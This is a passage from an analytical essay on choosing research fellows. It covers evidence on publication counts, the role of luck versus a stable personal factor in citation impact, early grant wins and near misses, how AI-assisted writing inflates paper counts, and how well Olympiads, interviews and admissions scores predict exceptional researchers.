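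The lack of an early success is even weaker evidence. Under the random-impact rule, someone who has written two of an eventual 40 papers has a one-in-twenty chance of having already written their best one.

A fellowship offers very few attempts. If 25 fellows write one paper each and have a hit ratio of 5 percent, the cohort has a 72 percent chance of at least one hit, but each fellow has a 95 percent chance of none. At LASR Labs, where each team of three or four writes one paper, a cohort of the same size makes only seven or eight attempts. A program that judged its fellows by whether their fellowship paper became a hit would mostly reward luck. Most of a fellow's attempts will come after the program ends, so it matters a great deal whether the fellow stays in the field.

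The equal-odds rule compares prolific people with less prolific people, so it doesn't imply that a program should push its fellows to write more papers. A fellow who doubles their output by splitting each project in two will have twice as many papers but probably no more discoveries.

### Eminent samples, citations and padded records

Most of this evidence comes from people who had already succeeded. All 50 neurosurgeons were eminent, and the physicists had published for at least 20 years. Samples like these can hide a link between volume and quality. Suppose a list of eminent scientists includes only people with at least two hits. Someone with 10 papers needs a hit ratio of 20 percent to qualify, while someone with 40 needs only 5 percent. The less prolific people on the list will have unusually high ratios, even if the ratio is unrelated to volume in the whole field. If prolific scientists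 have better ratios in the whole field, the list could make the two groups look equal.

Studies of prize winners can mislead for a similar reason. Erkol, Sikdar and colleagues (2022) examined the publication records of Nobel laureates in *Consistency pays off in science* and suggested that the best path to success may be to produce high-quality work consistently, rather than to publish a great deal or have just a few hits. That fits the work of Sinatra and colleagues, where paper counts performed poorly. But laureates are such a small group that advice drawn from their careers may not suit someone choosing among hundreds of students.

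Even in an ordinary sample, defining hits by citations gives prolific authors credit for unimportant papers that happen to become highly cited. *Counting publications and citations* (2013) describes a hypothetical field in which 10 percent of papers have a high impact and the rest have almost none. Researcher A has written 100 papers and been highly influential, while Researcher B has written 500 papers, none of them important. In this example, 55 percent of important papers become highly cited, but so do 5 percent of unimportant ones. If 20 of A's papers are important, A can expect 15 highly cited papers, 11 of them important. B can expect 25, all of them unimportant, so anyone who counts highly cited papers will prefer B.

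A's hit ratio is 15 percent and B's is 5 percent, so ranking them by hit ratio would put them in the right order. But applicants can easily game ratios too, by leaving weak papers off a list or never finishing risky projects. Rewarding high ratios would encourage caution, which makes little sense for a program looking for outliers.

People can inflate a paper count by splitting results, joining large teams or picking easy topics. Universities already rewarded publication, so the scientists in these studies had some reason to do this, but their number of papers still tracked their number of hits fairly well. A fellowship that announced a preference for prolific applicants would strengthen the incentive, and its applicants' paper counts would probably become less informative than those in the studies.

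### When AI makes papers cheap

Nearly all the careers in these studies date from when writing a paper took a lot of work, so a long publication list showed at least persistence. AI has reduced that work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used word patterns in abstracts to detect when an author first wrote with a language model, then compared that author's later output with that of similar authors who had not adopted one. Adopters posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv (physics, mathematics and computer science), 53 percent more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60 percent more on SSRN (social science).

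Kusumegi and colleagues do not present these as causal effects, since people may take up AI when they have a lot to write. They also did not measure hits. If the extra papers on arXiv were as likely to be hits as the others, adopters would have 36 percent more hits and the equal-odds rule would still hold. If none of the extra papers were hits, an adopter's hit ratio would fall from, say, 5 percent to 3.7 percent, and a longer publication list would no longer indicate more discoveries.

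The gain also varied by group. On arXiv it was 43 percent for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24 percent for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. So differences in paper counts now partly reflect who uses AI and how much it helps them. But if writing in a second language used to hold a good researcher back, the paper count may now be a fairer measure of that person's research.

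Good prose has become a worse guide to quality. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2024.

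Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, offer some evidence on the other side. They examined 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends in vocabulary, structure and range of topics continued after 2022 with few detectable breaks. The share of technical terms kept rising, which a flood of empty text would not produce. But a paper can have normal sections and plenty of technical terms and still contribute nothing, so these findings don't settle whether the hit ratio has fallen.

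Both datasets also end before the largest changes. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. In November 2026 its public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665, even though the conference had begun limiting each author to five. The number of researchers in the field cannot have doubled in a year. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

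Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, wrote that works made almost entirely by AI, and comparable to papers at the major theory conferences, were becoming more frequent. Such papers are a bigger problem for selection than bad ones would be. A program could deal with bad papers by counting only hits, but if AI can also produce hits, even a high hit ratio may be weak evidence of what the applicant can do. Defining a hit as a paper in the top 1 percent for its year would also hide the change, because the number of hits doubles whenever the number of papers does.

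Conferences have started to limit how many papers each author can submit, which also makes paper counts harder to interpret. For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 submissions, and allows only one from authors who have never published at a major AI conference. Many fellowship applicants are in that second group, so they can't show sustained output at ICLR however much they produce. AAAI, another large AI conference, limits each author to ten submissions but doesn't count those to its AI alignment track. AI safety researchers can therefore submit more papers there than researchers in other areas, which makes it hard to compare the two groups' paper counts.

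*How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to stop relying on volume. Committees would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. A fellowship that did the same could still use papers from before AI became widespread as evidence of sustained output, but many of its youngest applicants will have no such papers.

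## How much of a career's success is the person and how much is luck

A program that chooses people by their records needs to know how much of a record would repeat if the same person started again. Sinatra and colleagues built their model to separate what stays the same across a scientist's papers and what changes with each paper.

### The Q model

The model treats a paper's impact as the product of two numbers:

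c = Q × p

Here c is the number of citations the paper has after ten years. The luck factor, p, represents the project's potential and is drawn at random from the same distribution for every scientist. Q is the scientist's multiplier, which stays constant over their career. Any scientist can draw a low p and write an unimportant paper, but a very high-impact paper usually takes both a high Q and a high p.

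Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log c = log Q + log p. Because p doesn't depend on Q, the variances also add. Among the 2,887 physicists, the variance was 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q, so luck accounts for 0.93/1.14, or 82 percent, of the variation in the impact of single papers.

Suppose Anna has a Q of 2, about the 30th percentile of these physicists, and Ben has a Q of 4, about the 84th. The table shows how many citations each gets from the same draw. The counts are low because the data include only citations from the *Physical Review* journals.

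| Percentile of the draw | p | Anna's citations (Q = 2) | Ben's citations (Q = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| 50th | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 90th | 8.6 | 17 | 35 |
| 99th | 24 | 47 | 95 |

If each writes one paper, Anna's will do better 31 percent of the time. If each writes 20, her average log citations will be higher only 1 percent of the time.

The gap is wider for hits. A hit here is a paper with more than 50 citations, which puts it in roughly the top 3 percent of this group. Each of Anna's papers has a 0.9 percent chance of being a hit and each of Ben's has a 4.8 percent chance, so doubling Q makes a hit more than five times as likely. With 40 papers each, Anna has a 29 percent chance of at least one hit and Ben an 86 percent chance.

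Luck's share also depends on which outcome we measure. The model's variances imply that luck explains 82 percent of the differences between single papers, about 40 percent of the differences between scientists' most-cited papers, and about 7 percent of the differences in career citation totals, for careers of about 28 papers. The last two figures attribute the number of papers someone writes to the person, though funding and health also affect it.

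Q by itself is not very unequal among physicists. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q gets about three times as many citations from a given draw as the median physicist. If everyone wrote the same number of papers, the top 1 percent would hold only 3 percent of total citations, by the top-share formula.

### How many papers it takes to measure Q

To estimate Q, Sinatra and colleagues take the logarithm of each paper's ten-year citations, average the logarithms, subtract the average of log p (0.92 for the physicists), and undo the logarithm. For papers with 5, 10 and 40 citations, the average logarithm is 2.53. Subtracting 0.92 leaves 1.61, so Q is about 5. Averaging logarithms limits the effect of one famous paper, but only in a long record. If one paper had ten times as many citations, the estimate would rise by 12 percent for someone with 20 papers and more than double for someone with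 three.

Sinatra and colleagues report that the error in Q falls below 10 percent after 20 papers. Their variances suggest a larger error for a typical person, about 20 percent in either direction, since √(0.93/20) is 0.22. The table below uses the same variances to show how quickly a record becomes informative. Its last column gives the best guess of Q, after allowing for luck, for someone whose papers average three times the typical number of citations.

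| Papers | Correlation between average log citations and log Q | Best guess of Q, compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 0.83 | 2.1 times |
| 20 | 0.90 | 2.5 times |
| 50 | 0.96 | 2.7 times |

Even someone who knew Q exactly could not predict the impact of a researcher's next paper well, because the correlation between log Q and the log impact of a single paper is only 0.43.

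Q seems to be stable. Sinatra and colleagues estimated it separately from the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers. For 95 percent of these scientists, the two estimates differed by no more than they would if the papers had come in random order. Q leaves out changes within a career, such as the hot streaks that Liu and colleagues found. Their model includes those changes and also reproduces the differences between scientists that Q explains.

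Sinatra and colleagues also used early papers to predict the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each. They estimated Q from the first 20 papers of scientists who eventually wrote at least 100, and predicted the h-index at 40 papers. For 71 percent of the scientists, the actual h-index was within two standard deviations of the prediction. When they used the first 50 papers to predict the h-index at 70 papers, the figure was 81 percent. If the model's standard deviations had been accurate, both figures would have been about 95 percent. The first test was also fairly easy, because half of the 40 papers had been used to estimate Q.

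Q identified Nobel laureates better than total citations, the most-cited paper or the h-index, which all did about equally well. An estimate of Q from early papers alone also beat the early versions of those measures. But these results show only that Q ranks laureates higher than the other measures do. Nobel Prizes are so rare that most scientists with a high Q never win one.

### How luck compares across fields

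*Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2020) fitted the Q model to 28 kinds of creative work, including film directing, hip-hop, writing books and 14 sciences. It measured impact by citations for papers, number of ratings for films and books, and plays for songs. In every field, luck accounted for slightly more of the variance than the personal factor did, from 50.7 percent in classical music and hip-hop to 55.5 percent in space science and astronomy. Luck's share in theoretical computer science was 51.7 percent, among the lowest of the sciences.

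These shares are far below the 82 percent for Sinatra and colleagues' physicists, and the choice of field does not explain the gap. An earlier version of the study, *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019), lists variances for physics that put luck's share at 54 percent. The two projects used different citation databases and different rules for including a scientist, and Janosov and colleagues rescaled impact to make fields comparable. Film producers, zoologists and rock musicians also all fall within five percentage points of each other, which is a little suspicious because a method that biased every field's estimate toward the same value would produce the same pattern.

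The disagreement affects how much a selection program can learn from a short record. An estimate based on two papers would correlate 0.81 with log Q using the variances for theoretical computer science, compared with 0.56 using those for the physicists. If the lower figure for luck is right, a program could learn a lot from a short record, provided it could wait for the citations.

### Whether Q measures talent

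Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of available knowledge, but the model would fit just as well if Q came from something else that stays with a person. They say they do not know how Q depends on education, institution, gender or the size of the research community.

A researcher's topic could have a large effect on their measured Q. Suppose papers in one branch of physics get twice as many citations as equally good papers in another. A scientist with a median Q who had spent a whole career in the better-cited branch would then rank at about the 93rd percentile. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who studies popular language models could appear to have a higher Q than an equally able colleague who works on abstract theory.

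Individual collaborators seem to matter less. Sinatra and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors and, in a separate test, left out a scientist's collaborators one at a time. Q held up in both tests. Janosov and colleagues found that mathematicians, film directors and pop musicians were about as likely to become most central in their networks of collaborators after their biggest hit as before it. Randomizing the order of events produced much the same timing. These results make it unlikely that one famous coauthor explains a typical high Q. A strong department could still explain it, because the advantage would remain when any one colleague left.

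Reputation is harder to rule out. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* reviews studies in which academics evaluated higher-status authors more favorably, and argues that status matters most when quality is uncertain, as it is at the frontier of research. Citations measure attention, which can differ a lot from quality. In Janosov and colleagues' data, the number of ratings a film received correlated only weakly (0.15) with critics' scores, and the number of ratings a book received had almost no correlation with its average rating.

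*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) showed that reputation could produce much of the pattern without any difference in talent. In its simulation, 1,000 scientists each publish 25 papers. The first citations go to papers at random. In each later round, authors mostly copy citations from the previous round, and they are more likely to copy a citation to a scientist who is already highly cited. One citation in ten is a self-citation. The twenty rounds represent ten years.

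In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. Simkin puts the chance of anyone having three at 0.2 percent if citations had nothing to do with the author. He also argues that Sinatra and colleagues drew one of their comparison curves incorrectly. With the corrected curve, the Q model still fits better than pure luck, but by much less.

Copying is common. Simkin and a colleague had earlier traced misprints from one reference list to the next and estimated that authors copy about 80 percent of citations. He also cites the case of a nonexistent paper, a sample reference in a publisher's template, that collected 400 citations. And he found only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honors in mathematics, on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists, though that is still far more than chance would produce, because the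 list contains fewer than 1 percent of mathematicians.

Simkin's simulation shows what reputation could do, but its scientists publish all their papers at the start, so they have no careers to compare with real ones. If reputation were the main cause of a high Q, a scientist's later papers should do better than the early ones, because the scientist would be better known. Sinatra and colleagues found no such rise, and a scientist's best paper is as likely to come early as late. This counts against an advantage that builds up over a career, but not against one that a scientist has from the beginning, such as a place at a leading university, a famous adviser or a popular topic.

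A selection committee has reason to care how much of an applicant's success came from ability and how much from luck, because applicants bring their ability to a fellowship but may lose the benefits of having worked in a well-known laboratory.

### Scientists who just won or just missed a grant

Grant competitions test more directly whether success causes more success. Applicants just above the funding cutoff are very similar to those just below it, so later differences between the two groups probably come from the funding decision.

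*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studies the main grant program for young scientists in the Netherlands. Its early-career grant gives recent PhDs €250,000, and its midcareer grant gives up to €800,000. The paper compares the lowest-ranked winners of the early-career grant with the highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just won | Just missed |
|---|---|---|
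| Applied for a midcareer grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a midcareer grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much money in later grants as the near misses, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the first grant. Winning also led to higher positions, but not to a measurable increase in publications, citations or h-index.

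Part of the gap arose because people who narrowly missed the first grant stopped applying. Among those who did apply for a midcareer grant, about 44 percent of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25 percent of the near misses. Bol and colleagues suggest that the first grant may have impressed committees, but winners may also have had more time and money to prepare a strong proposal. ESB, a Dutch economics journal, noted that media coverage left the cause unclear, with one account pointing to committees that favor earlier winners and another to rejected applicants who apply less often. Under either explanation, a small early difference grew much larger over time. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, accept that some concentration of grants reflects real differences between researchers, but warn that feedback from early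 success can exaggerate those differences.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found what looks like the opposite in the United States. They followed junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the R01, a major NIH research grant averaging $1.3 million over five years. Of these, 561 scored just above the cutoff and 623 just below. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of ten measures before the decision, including earlier papers, hits and citations.

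Near misses were more likely than narrow winners to leave. The estimated effect of one near miss was a 12.6 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over the next ten years. But those who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners, and a larger share of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1 percent were in the top 5 percent by citations for their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for the winners.

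The near misses may have done better only because the less committed or less able among them left. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed people from the winning group until equal shares of the two groups remained. They removed winners with few hits and many papers, to make the remaining winners look as good as possible. The near misses still did better. Wang and colleagues concluded that failure itself had probably improved some people's work, perhaps through greater effort, but they could not identify how. Changes of topic, collaborators or institution did not explain the gap.

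The evidence that the rejection itself caused the improvement is weaker than the evidence that the groups differed. Wang and colleagues used only the difference created by the cutoff to estimate that a near miss raised citations per paper by 34 percent, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bol and colleagues found that winning brings later funding and promotion, while Wang and colleagues looked mainly at the quality of papers. The Dutch comparison of output also included applicants who didn't apply for another grant, while the main American comparison covered only those who stayed in the NIH system. Suppose that 88 near misses remain for every 100 narrow winners, and that each person writes the same number of papers. The near misses' hit ratio is 21 percent higher, which roughly makes up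 for the people who left, so as a group they produce only about 6 percent more hits than the winners (0.88 × 1.21 = 1.06).

Early success therefore causes some kinds of later success, especially funding, rank and staying in the system. Neither study found that it made people better researchers. A committee should be careful about counting an applicant's grants and titles as separate signs of ability, because one narrow win can lead to several of them. The committee also has little reason to mark down someone who was rejected early and kept going.

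### Predicting the next five years

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026), in *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, tested how well a researcher's recent record predicts their next one. They compared about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions over two consecutive five-year periods. In each period they ranked people within their institution by number of papers, citations per paper and citations to their best paper.

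Of the three rankings, the one by number of papers was the most stable between periods, and the one by citations per paper varied much more. The average of all three rankings in the first period predicted the second period better than any single ranking, but exceptional papers remained only weakly predictable, even for people with strong records. This agrees with the Q model, in which a person's usual level persists but a very successful paper also needs luck.

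Stable output may also partly reflect a researcher's position. The head of a large laboratory may be an author on most of its papers, and will probably still run it five years later. The study also included only researchers with at least two papers in the first period, which excludes many people at the stage when they would apply to a fellowship.

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados then looked for which division of a research budget would have done best in the second period. The best lottery they found funded only five of the 4,400 researchers. They attribute this to heavy tails combined with partial predictability, but their scoring rule would reward concentration even without heavy tails. It multiplies each person's share of the money by their percentile rank, so a researcher's hundredth million euros counts as much as the first. Given any useful forecast, the best score under that rule comes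 from giving everything to the people at the top, even if their results are only slightly better than everyone else's.

### What a short record can show

The second premise of the case for exceptional fellows was that inequality reflects lasting differences between people. Much of it does, at least among established scientists. Some consistently write better-cited papers than others, and luck in individual papers cannot explain that. It is still unclear how much of the difference is due to ability, and some of what looks like a strong record comes from earlier successes.

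A more practical problem for a fellowship is that these differences take a long time to show. If the physicists' variances apply, an applicant with two papers that have three times the typical number of citations probably has a Q only about 1.4 times the median. Applicants may differ more than the physicists, who had all lasted at least 20 years in research. If the variance of log Q were twice as large among applicants, the correlation between two papers' citations and log Q would rise from 0.56 to 0.69.

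Even that assumes the program can see ten years of citations, but an applicant's papers are usually only a year or two old. The median physicist in the sample wrote 28 papers in a career of at least 20 years. At a steady pace, the first 20 papers would take 14 years or more, and the last of them would need another ten years to collect its citations.

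## What predicts exceptional researchers before they have a record

A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review objected that past citations are of little use for choosing people early in their careers. Citations predict later citations partly because of cumulative advantage, and they don't yet exist when a good forecast would be most valuable. The commenter compared this to investing in startups, where a stake costs far more once the company has shown it can grow.

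One of the review's authors replied that there is at least one good early predictor, since scores in a high-school mathematics contest predict later achievements in mathematics. Researchers have tested few other predictors in a comparable way. Most studies test whether a score identifies people who do well, and only a few test whether it identifies people who do extraordinarily well.

### Science Olympiads

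The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which up to six students from each country attempt six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum of 42. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) followed 4,710 contestants from 1981 to 2000. Their average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11. The table shows how later achievements rose with the score, after adjustment for country and year. The last column gives the estimates for a difference of one standard deviation in score.

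| Later outcome | Average for all participants | Change per extra IMO point | Relative change for 11 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | +1 percentage point | +50% |
| Mathematics papers | | +2.6% | +33% |
| Citations to them | | +4.3% | +59% |
| Invited speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | +0.1 percentage points | about +110% |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.03 percentage points | about +165% |

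The score predicts both ordinary success (the first three rows) and extreme success (the last two), but it makes a larger relative difference at the extreme. The last two figures are rough, partly because a straight line fits such rare outcomes badly and would give the lowest scorers a negative chance of a Fields Medal. Points on the hardest problems predicted later achievement better than points on easier ones.

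Agarwal and Gaule also found that an IMO gold medalist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a PhD from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. That figure depends on very few people, since 0.2 percent of 4,710 is about nine. The Fields Medal also goes only to mathematicians aged 40 or under, which favors people who showed promise early.

In a broader test, *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) matched participants in five science Olympiads to the winners of 126 major science prizes between 2010 and 2023. About one in 56 IMO gold medalists had won such a prize, compared with about one in 4,100 undergraduates from ten leading universities. For the 2000 Olympiads only, they also checked how many of the top 100 scorers in each subject later earned a PhD.

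| Olympiad | Top scorers who earned a PhD | Gold medalists' rate of winning a major prize, compared with the undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 65% | about 70 times |
| Informatics | 46% | about 17 times |
| Physics | 66% | no clear difference |
| Chemistry | 66% | no clear difference |
| Biology | 48% | no winners found |

Alumni of the chemistry Olympiad become scientists as often as alumni of the mathematics one, but they had won only one major prize. Informatics alumni have the lowest share of PhDs but the second-highest rate of prizes. A program that judged the five contests by how many of their stars became scientists would therefore be misled about which ones find outliers. The prize counts are small, though, with 10 for informatics alumni and 9 for physics alumni.

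The comparison with undergraduates also overstates how well the Olympiads predict success, because the undergraduates include students who never meant to become scientists and some who enrolled as late as 2009 and have had little time to win anything. Comparisons between Olympiads avoid this problem.

Agarwal and colleagues do not know why mathematics does so well. IMO participants won 11 prizes outside mathematics, so the contest seems to measure more than mathematical talent. Its problems may test a kind of reasoning that matters in many sciences. Its medalists may also come from a larger pool, since the contest needs only pen and paper. The prestige of a medal is a less likely explanation. Agarwal and Gaule compared people just above and below the medal cutoffs and found that a better medal did not make a PhD more likely.

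A medal is a strong reason to look closely at an applicant, though even an IMO gold medalist has only about a 2 percent chance of winning a major prize. The lack of a medal is only weak evidence against an applicant, since about 95 percent of the prizewinners, and 87 percent of those in mathematics, never competed in these Olympiads. Fewer than 10 percent of IMO participants have been women, and many talented students live where nobody organizes a contest.

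A committee that looked only at papers would miss some talented people from low-income countries. IMO participants from these countries wrote 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than participants from rich countries with the same score, and received 56 percent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a PhD in mathematics. Some may have trained harder for the contest or preferred other careers, but weaker universities and lack of money probably account for part of the gap.

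### Precocious youth

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, at Vanderbilt University, follows people who did very well on standardized tests as adolescents. Lubinski and Benbow's *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* covers more than 5,000 participants in five cohorts. Medical Xpress (2016) described a related group of 259 students from a Duke University talent search who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age. By age 40, 37 percent had a doctorate, compared with about 1 percent of the American population. Nine percent held a patent and 7.5 percent were tenured professors.

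These are high rates of ordinary success, since most tenured professors and patent holders are not outliers. The study's four-decade follow-up, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell), comes closer to measuring exceptional output. It reports 7,572 refereed articles, 681 patents and $358 million in grants across two cohorts, and 4.1 percent of participants had tenure at a major research university. But these totals don't show whether a few people produced most of the work, or whether those few had the highest scores as children.

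### Interviews, work samples and ability tests

Psychologists have studied hiring for much longer than anyone has studied fellowships. They usually measure a method's validity, meaning how well it predicts job performance. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the validity estimates they had published a year earlier with a very influential set from 1998.

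| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Validity that 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and interviewers rate the answers on a fixed scale. This does much better than an ordinary conversation, although its validity varies a lot across settings. Combining methods does better still. Six methods together reached a validity of 0.61, and leaving out the ability test lowered this only to 0.56.

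The estimates fell mainly because earlier reviews had overcorrected for range restriction. The people an employer hires tend to have more similar scores than the people who applied, which weakens any correlation measured among them. Earlier reviews raised their estimates to compensate. But about 80 percent of the studies had tested current employees, who had almost never been hired using the test in question. The range of their scores had usually narrowed very little, so the correction was far too large. Sackett and colleagues also cite a newer review of 113 studies from this century, which puts the validity of ability tests at only 0.23.

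An ability test might be more useful to a fellowship than these figures suggest, because fellows are still learning, and ability has long predicted success in training better than it predicts performance at work. But nobody has yet rechecked the training estimates for the same mistake. Work samples and knowledge tests suit only applicants who have already learned some of the work.

All of these validities concern overall job performance, mostly outside research. A correlation of 0.42 could come from interviews that reliably screen out poor candidates but cannot distinguish good candidates from exceptional ones, or from interviews that identify only the exceptional ones. The second kind would be much more useful to a program looking for outliers.

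### When admissions scores predict nothing

The most discouraging results come from programs that train doctors to do research. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025), in *Admissions to MD-PhD programs*, studied 4,659 alumni of 80 such programs, and 593 people who had entered the programs at the University of Pennsylvania and the Albert Einstein College of Medicine. They fitted a model to 70 percent of the people and tested it on the other 30 percent. The model used college grades, scores on the Medical College Admission Test (MCAT), years between college and the program, and details such as age and sex.

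The model could not predict who would finish within eight years, who would later work somewhere that suited their training, or who would spend at least half their time on research. For the last two outcomes, Brass and colleagues also compared only the top and bottom fifths by grades or MCAT score, but this did not improve prediction.

The data from the two schools included the admissions committees' overall scores, which took account of interviews, but adding these scores did not help predict which 70 of the 593 people would leave without both degrees. Among the 255 who had completed all their training, even the papers they had published as PhD students did not predict where they would work. *Validity of the Medical College Admission Test for predicting MD–PhD student outcomes* (Bills and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of Vanderbilt's program, likewise found that the MCAT did not predict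 how many papers students published or what their first independent position would be.

These findings don't show what predicts outliers, because Brass and colleagues counted any job in academia, government, a research institute or the drug industry as a good outcome. About 80 percent of the alumni had such a job, and a future Nobel laureate would have counted the same as a professor who never published again.

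Their standard for success was also demanding. They measured predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and they treated 0.70 as the lowest acceptable value. Structured interviews, the best method in the hiring research, have a validity of 0.42. If scores and performance follow bell curves, that corresponds to an AUC of 0.69 for telling above-average performers from below-average ones, which is just under the minimum.

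### How admission hides a good predictor

Everyone Brass and colleagues studied had already won a place, so range restriction may explain some of what they found. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a program and take a test that correlates 0.40 with later research success. Each standard deviation on the test adds 0.40 standard deviations to expected success. Everything else that affects success, including luck, has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.40²), or 0.917.

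The program admits the 100 people with the highest scores. Their scores are much closer together, with a spread only 0.411 times that of all applicants. Differences in test scores now create a spread in success of only 0.40 × 0.411, or 0.164, while everything else still contributes 0.917. The correlation among the people admitted is

0.164 / √(0.164² + 0.917²) = 0.18

The test is just as good as before, but it now explains 3 percent of the variation in success instead of 16 percent.

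Most programs weigh several things, which makes a good predictor even harder to detect. Someone who gets in with a low test score must have impressed the committee in some other way. Suppose the program adds the test score to a rating of research experience that is equally informative and unrelated to the test. Among the people it admits, those with low test scores will tend to have more experience, which partly offsets their lower scores.

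| Share of applicants admitted | Correlation if the program uses only the test | Correlation if it adds the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.09 |

In recent years, about 1,800 people have applied to MD-PhD programs each year and 700 have entered, or 39 percent. If the programs had chosen them on the test and the rating together, a true correlation of 0.40 would shrink to 0.17 among those who entered, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58. Brass and colleagues would have counted that as a failure. So a score could be about as good as the best methods in hiring and still look useless in a study like theirs. Comparing the top and bottom fifths might not help either, because people in the bottom fifth got in on other strengths.

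Range restriction is a more plausible explanation for the MCAT's weak predictive power than for that of grades. Alumni who ended up in suitable workplaces differed from the others in average MCAT score, though the two groups overlapped heavily. Their average grades did not differ significantly. With thousands of alumni, a correlation of even 0.1 between grades and workplace would almost certainly have produced a detectable difference, so grades are probably a poor predictor of who stays in research, even among applicants.

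### Whether grant reviewers can pick the best proposals

Grant reviewers have more information than a test score provides, because they read a detailed research plan. NIH reviewers give each proposal a percentile score, where 0 is best. An analysis published in 2015 covered more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar records, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer papers in the top 1 percent by citations, and 22 percent fewer in the top 0.1 percent. The reviewers had noticed something that the applicants' records didn't show, and their scores were more informative about exceptional papers than about citations in general.

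Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these, the score explained 0.8 percent of the variation in citations, and its AUC for identifying grants with above-median citations was 0.54. Seventeen percent of the grants with a perfect score produced no citations. Grants scored 2 or better did stand out, but the scores barely distinguished among the rest. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers could identify the best 20 percent of proposals and let a lottery choose among them.

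Range restriction accounts for part of the disagreement. Dropping the worst-scored quarter of the grants cut the spread of scores from about 10 points to 5.6. By the same arithmetic as in the example, the correlation of 0.09 that Fang and colleagues found would be about 0.16 across all the funded grants, which is still weak.

The rest of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. Fang and colleagues asked how well a score predicts the result of a single grant, and found that it does so very poorly. The earlier analysis measured how much average results differ between better and worse scores. Fang and colleagues' own estimate of that difference is large, at 96 citations for every ten points, compared with a median of about 128 citations per grant in their data. Some of this difference may reflect the year of the award, since older grants tended to have worse scores and papers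 attracted fewer citations then. But a score can predict single grants poorly and still separate groups with very different averages.

The correlation for all applicants, whose percentile scores run from 0 to 100, is probably lower than 0.42. Extending the correction to all of them gives 0.42, as good as a structured interview, but the formula assumes that citations fall at the same rate across the whole range. At that rate, a grant scored at the 60th percentile would have fewer than zero citations. Nobody can check the true figure, because the rejected applicants never got to do the research with NIH money.

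### Which predictors have evidence about outliers

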